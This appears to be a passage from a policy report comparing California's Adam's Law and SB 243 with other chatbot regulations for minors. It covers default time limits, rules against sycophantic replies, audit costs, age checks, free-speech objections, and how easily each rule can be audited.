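Adam's Law deletes the section of SB 243 that gives companies extra duties towards users they know are minors. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the deletion. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. As the law is written, companies will therefore have no duty under either law to show minors a break reminder from January to June 2027.

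The gap may be an unintended result of simplifying the rules. TechNet had complained that companies would face two overlapping sets of notices, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested aligning the two laws. Deleting the older duties removed the overlap, but apparently six months too early.

Losing the reminder would matter little, but the same deletion removes the duty to take measures against sexually explicit content for minors. That loss is potentially more serious, although other laws on obscenity and child abuse material still apply. The crisis protocol stays in force for users of all ages. Companies can keep their existing protections voluntarily, and the legislature could restore the duties early in the year with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately.

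### Rules in other places

Most other laws on chatbots regulate time much more lightly than California will. New York's companion law has required a notice at least every three hours since November 2025, but the notice only has to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Unlike SB 243's break reminder, New York's notice also applies to adults.

A later New York bill, S9051, focuses on chatbots' replies. According to Ambrose, it would ban chatbots with "unsafe features", including outputs that prioritise flattery. The California committee says the bill passed in 2026, but Ambrose still described it as a proposal in August. Some people who wrote to the committee wanted SB 1119 to copy the New York bill.

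China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, banned services from obstructing users who want to leave, and required a human to take over when a user expressed suicidal intent. Like New York's notice, the reminder applied to adults too. It was far milder than China's limits on how long minors can play online games.

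Other American states have focused on particular risks. Ambrose lists Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Washington and Iowa among those with crisis-referral measures similar to California's. Colorado's HB 1263 bans giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. The ban could reduce use in much the same way as a less flattering model would, though it is neither a time limit nor a rule on the chatbot's advice.

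In Congress, the CHATBOT Act would require a family account for children under 13 and make it optional for teenagers. Teenagers without one would have the most protective settings locked on, much as in California. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) justifies limiting both time and memory on the grounds that long conversations increase "chatbot drift". This reasoning supports combining the two limits more strongly than it supports a time limit alone.

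The *SAFE KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026) defines parental settings to include usage limits, in nearly the same words as Adam's Law. The GUARD Act would go further by banning AI companions for minors. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Virginia's law is the closest social media equivalent to California's daily cap. Since January 2026, it has limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app by default, and a parent can raise or lower that limit. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the law in federal court on free-speech grounds.

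| Law or bill | Users covered | Rule on time | Main rules on replies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Known minors for the time rule | Break reminder at least every three hours | Crisis protocol; no sexually explicit content for minors | In force, but duties to minors appear to lapse on 1 January 2027 |
| Adam's Law, California | Under 18 | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | 14 kinds of behaviour to prevent; crisis protocol | Main duties from 1 July 2027 |
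| New York companion law | Everyone | None; notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Crisis protocol | In force since November 2025 |
| Chinese draft | Everyone | Reminder after two hours | No obstruction of leaving; human takeover in a suicidal crisis | Draft of December 2025 |
| CHATBOT Act, United States | Minors | Limits set by default to the most protective setting | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Bill introduced in April 2026 |
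| Virginia social media law | Under 16 | One hour a day on each app by default | None | Effective date January 2026; challenged in court |

### The dispute over time limits

Supporters of Adam's Law argue that parents can't keep up with every new product and that protection should not depend on whether they find the right setting. Evidence that few people switch on optional tools supports this argument. Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

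OpenAI also supports the bill, though perhaps not every part equally. In *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom, OpenAI lists the provisions it backs, including age checks, independent audits and tools for parents to limit use. The letter does not mention the one-hour and two-hour defaults, and OpenAI hopes further study will "improve key provisions". In the company's public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) emphasises that AI is not social media and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure doesn't measure how many hours they spend on each activity, so it can't establish whether two hours is enough.

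OpenAI also defends memory as a way to recognise worrying patterns across conversations. This is a good reason to remember signs of danger, which the law already allows, but a much weaker reason to remember everything else.

Ambrose, of the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the fullest case against government time limits. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying failed social media rules because of an "addiction" narrative that research does not support. Ambrose also argues that children can evade a cap with a second account, and that parents know better than the state how much time suits their child. Ambrose would instead encourage companies to offer time limits as a parental control.

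California's law partly addresses this by letting parents change the limits. The remaining disagreement is about which limits should apply when a parent does nothing. The objection to the word "addiction" is also weaker than it sounds, since a teenager can lose sleep by using a chatbot without being addicted. But lost sleep is mainly an argument for a night-time limit, which California left out. No chatbot trial seems to support the two-hour figure.

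### The dispute over replies and costs

Critics of the rules on replies mostly object that they are vague. Ambrose suggests that one user might find "please" and "thank you" polite and another find them sycophantic. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the ban on discouraging breaks did not distinguish manipulation from ordinary conversation. The coalition warned that companies unsure of the boundary might withdraw useful tools.

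"Please" is an easy case under a rule against excessive praise, but it is harder to judge a chatbot that tells a nervous 13-year-old that a mediocre poem is wonderful. Companies are required to take reasonable measures, so a single misjudged compliment doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Ambrose also points out that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this preference is a poor guide to what is good for users.

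The coalition's other main complaint was cost. It reported that companies audited under the European Union's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on outside fees, partly because qualified auditors were scarce. As concessions, the legislature required audits every two years instead of annually, with the first due by January 2029, and exempted companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032. It also removed punitive damages from the bill. Newsom signed two other bills that week setting standards for independent AI auditors, DanvilleSanRamon reported.

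Gizmodo reported that a late amendment narrowed the situations in which families can sue, and that it was unclear whether lobbying by OpenAI played a part. Families can still sue if a breach of either the time limits or the rules on replies causes harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

The audit exemption for smaller companies makes economic sense, but it means that most of the small companion sites that recruited teenagers from Character.AI will not need an audit for years, even though they may have weaker safeguards than a large company's chatbot. They still have to follow the rest of the law if they serve users in California.

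### Age checks and free speech

Any rule that treats children differently requires companies to find out who is a child. Ambrose objects that compulsory age checks can make adults give up their anonymity, and that some adults have no government ID. Adam's Law relies first on an age bracket that a parent sets on the child's phone or computer, which requires no ID. This resembles Ambrose's proposal for a child setting, but depends on parents setting the age bracket.

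A company can also skip age checks and give everyone the children's version. It then must not loosen the default limits unless it actually knows that the user is not a child. This option protects privacy, but an adult who values anonymity could end up with a two-hour cap.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto one of the other bills, which restricts "addictive" social media features for under-16s. According to Lecher, the group argued that the bill defines those features so broadly that it would effectively ban children from social media and cut them off from essential information. The criticism was not aimed at Adam's Law, which keeps chatbots available to children. But a time cap can also cut children off from information, though less completely. A teenager who has used up two hours on homework could not then ask the chatbot about contraception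 or abuse at home.

Both kinds of rule could be challenged under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. A time limit applies whatever the subject, and courts usually scrutinise such rules less strictly than rules about content. But it blocks good conversations along with bad ones. A rule on replies does not restrict access, but it requires the state to decide which replies are unacceptable.

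The committee's staff argue that a chatbot has no speech rights of its own, and that its words may be too far removed from any human's choices to count as a company's expression. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster in this respect. But Sunstein also warns that restricting AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings, which could include users who want to read a chatbot's replies. In the Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the lawsuit proceed. The case then settled, so it produced no authoritative ruling.

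### Whether a clock or a reply is easier to audit

A time limit is much easier to check than a rule on replies. An auditor can open a test account marked as a child's, chat for an hour, and see whether access stops. The company's records can also show how many children without a linked parent chatted for more than two hours in a day. If the records are accurate, that number should be zero.

The auditor still has to settle definitions, such as whether time counts while a chat is open but idle, and when a new session starts. Once those are clear, two auditors should reach the same answer. Enforcement is also simple. If a faulty timer failed to stop 10,000 children and a court treated this as one negligent violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 per child, or $50 million in total.

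Replies vary from one conversation to the next, so an auditor needs a large sample. Suppose that a chatbot gives a forbidden reply in a fraction r of conversations. The chance of finding none in n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 ÷ r

An auditor would have to check about 3,000 conversations to be fairly sure of finding a failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, even if the auditor recognised every failure. Many failures will be hard to recognise. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed with one another, and praise that is "disproportionate to the context" may be just as hard to judge.

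Some rules on replies are much easier to test than others. An auditor can tell fairly reliably whether a chatbot claimed to be conscious or gave a suicidal user a hotline number. There will also be a public count of crisis referrals, because from July 2027 companies must report each year how many they issued, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A rising count could mean that the chatbot recognises more of the people in danger, that more people are in danger, or that it has started giving the hotline number to people who don't need it.

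Adam's Law deals with the difficulty partly by requiring an audit of the company's procedures. The auditor must report what the company's policies are, whether it followed them, and how it tested its safeguards. This is practical, but a company with well-documented procedures can still have a chatbot that flatters children. Tests by outsiders on ordinary accounts, like those Common Sense Media ran on ChatGPT's teenage version, would help catch that.

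Regulators may be tempted to focus on time limits because breaches are easy to prove. A company could then pass every check on its time limits while its chatbot gave dangerous answers in the first ten minutes of use.
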